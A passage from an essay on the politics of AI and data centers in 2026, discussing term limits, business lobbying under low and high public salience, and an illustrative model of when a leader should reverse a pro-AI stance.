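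Close ties to billionaires can even make an issue harder for a leader to manage. In *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, an interview with Gultasli, Culpepper said that billionaires such as Altman and Musk give people a recognizable face for a complicated dispute like the one over data centers. Photographs of a president with those billionaires make it easier for his opponents to blame him too.

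### Term limits

The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so voters can't punish him directly. Some evidence suggests that term limits change how politicians behave. The economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case studied American governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending changed when a governor couldn't run again, but only if the governor was a Democrat.

Trump's behavior in 2026 partly fits. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NPR that politicians typically shift when the public does, but that Trump wasn't doing so on data centers. Losing Congress didn't change his position either. Still, his October offer on electricity suggests that he cared about his party's results even when he wasn't on the ballot.

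Term limits can't be the main reason populists support AI. Modi and Meloni face no such limit, and Milei can seek a second term in 2027, yet all three promote it.

Trump's term limit does not free his successor from pressure from voters over AI. On November 11, Senator Josh Hawley became the highest-ranking Republican to back a nationwide moratorium on data centers, according to *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026). Hawley was already a critic of AI, so he had less to explain than Vance would if he backed a moratorium. But commentators often mention both men as possible candidates for 2028, and a Republican who wants the nomination now has to respond to Hawley's position.

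### Quiet politics

Companies have the most influence over a policy when few voters pay attention to it. Culpepper developed this idea in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of company takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few people follow takeover law, so legislators deferred to managers, who knew the subject and had better lobbyists. He thinks these advantages matter more than campaign donations.

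The advantage shrinks once the public starts to care. In the book's concluding chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." His example is executive pay, which managers had to fight over in public. According to the journal American Affairs, Mark Smith studied more than two thousand issues and found that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side.

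Data centers are now clearly a prominent political issue. Tech Oversight found that Democrats and their allies ran only two ads mentioning large technology companies from 2020 to 2024, but that campaigns in 136 federal and governors' races used such messages in 2026. The group wants Democrats to keep using these messages, so it has an interest in a high count. A separate NPR analysis, published by MPR News, found that more than $45 million had been spent since January on ads that mentioned data centers. Up to August, the money was split almost evenly between the parties, and both parties' ads were mostly critical of them. Mentions rose from a handful in January to about 164 in August.

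Other parts of AI policy remain quiet. The government keeps its tests of advanced models secret, and hardly any voters gave AI itself as the main reason for their midterm vote. Job losses worry many people but have not led to a bill that many voters could name. The industry has behaved as Culpepper would predict, withdrawing from contested races for Congress and succeeding in elections to a state legislature.

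More attention doesn't guarantee regulation either. Culpepper told Gultasli that large majorities favor regulating AI but that meaningful rules have not emerged. He sees moments of public anger as "temporary punctuations" in a system that business usually dominates. Such moments lead to laws only when somebody has a proposal ready. American legislators introduced about 200 bills on food hygiene between 1880 and 1900, and all failed. Congress acted in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* exposed conditions in the meatpacking industry. If a large employer fired thousands of people and boasted about the software replacing them, that might similarly lead to laws on AI and jobs.

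Populists attack the experts and elites that quiet lobbying depends on, but Culpepper notes that once in power they are as willing as other parties to make private deals with business. They can also exploit divisions between companies. Leading the Future and Public First spent millions against each other, and a divided industry finds it harder to resist a government with clear aims.

### The leader's choice in numbers

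A simple comparison shows how these pressures combine. If a leader stands firm, the loss is the share of supporters who oppose AI (O) multiplied by the share of those opponents who would change their vote over it (s). Reversing has its own cost (C), which includes damage to markets, lost donors, supporters who like AI, and a reputation for weakness. To compare the two, C has to be in the same unit, so it is the share of supporters whose loss would hurt the leader equally. Reversal is better than standing firm when:

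O × s > C

All the numbers below are illustrative. The first case assumes that AI remains a low priority for voters, that 30% of supporters oppose it, and that 5% of those opponents would change their vote. The 30% is slightly more than the quarter of Republicans who disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the UMass poll that Krugman cites. The second case follows a sharp rise in unemployment that people blame on AI. In both cases, a leader who reverses loses 5% of their support. A leader who makes a concession loses 0.5% but keeps half of the supporters they would otherwise lose.

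| | Today's low salience | After a sharp rise in unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters who oppose AI (O) | 30% | 40% |
| Opponents who would change their vote (s) | 5% | 20% |
| Cost of standing firm (O × s) | 1.5% | 8% |
| Cost of a concession (half of that, plus 0.5%) | 1.25% | 4.5% |
| Cost of reversing (C) | 5% | 5% |

Today, reversing would hurt a leader more than three times as much as standing firm. After the rise in unemployment, standing firm would hurt the most. A concession would hurt the least in both cases, though only slightly less than reversing in the second.

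The result depends more on the share of opponents who would change their vote than on how many opponents there are. If opposition among a leader's supporters rose to 40% but still only 5% of opponents would switch, the leader would lose 2% of supporters by standing firm, far less than by reversing. Even if every supporter opposed AI, the leader would lose 5%, the same as by reversing. But if opposition stayed at 30% and 20% of opponents would switch, the leader would lose 6% by standing firm, more than by reversing. Polls that measure only how many people dislike AI therefore leave out the more important number. Earlier research also found that governments follow public opinion more closely on issues the public considers important.

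The concession's advantage depends on how many people it satisfies. If it won back only 40% of the lost supporters in the second case, the leader would still lose 5.3% of their support, and would lose less by reversing. That is a real possibility for jobs, since the workers in Anelli and colleagues' experiment wanted limits on AI more than redistribution.

The cost of reversing could also change. If AI shares had already collapsed, a leader would have less to protect, and C might fall to 3%, making reversal the best choice in the second case. If AI companies were earning record profits while other employers cut jobs, the government might depend on them more, and C could rise to 10%. Standing firm would then be better than reversing even if 8% of supporters left. The comparison also favors reversal by assuming that it wins back every lost supporter, which the defeats of Merkel's party and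 of Abbott make doubtful.

A president who can't run again has less reason to worry about losing votes. If Trump cared about lost votes half as much as a candidate would, the 8% loss from standing firm in the second case would count as only 4% to him, less than the 5% loss from reversing, so he could hold his position. A Republican running in 2028 would count the full 8% and have reason to abandon that position, even with the same voters and the same economy.
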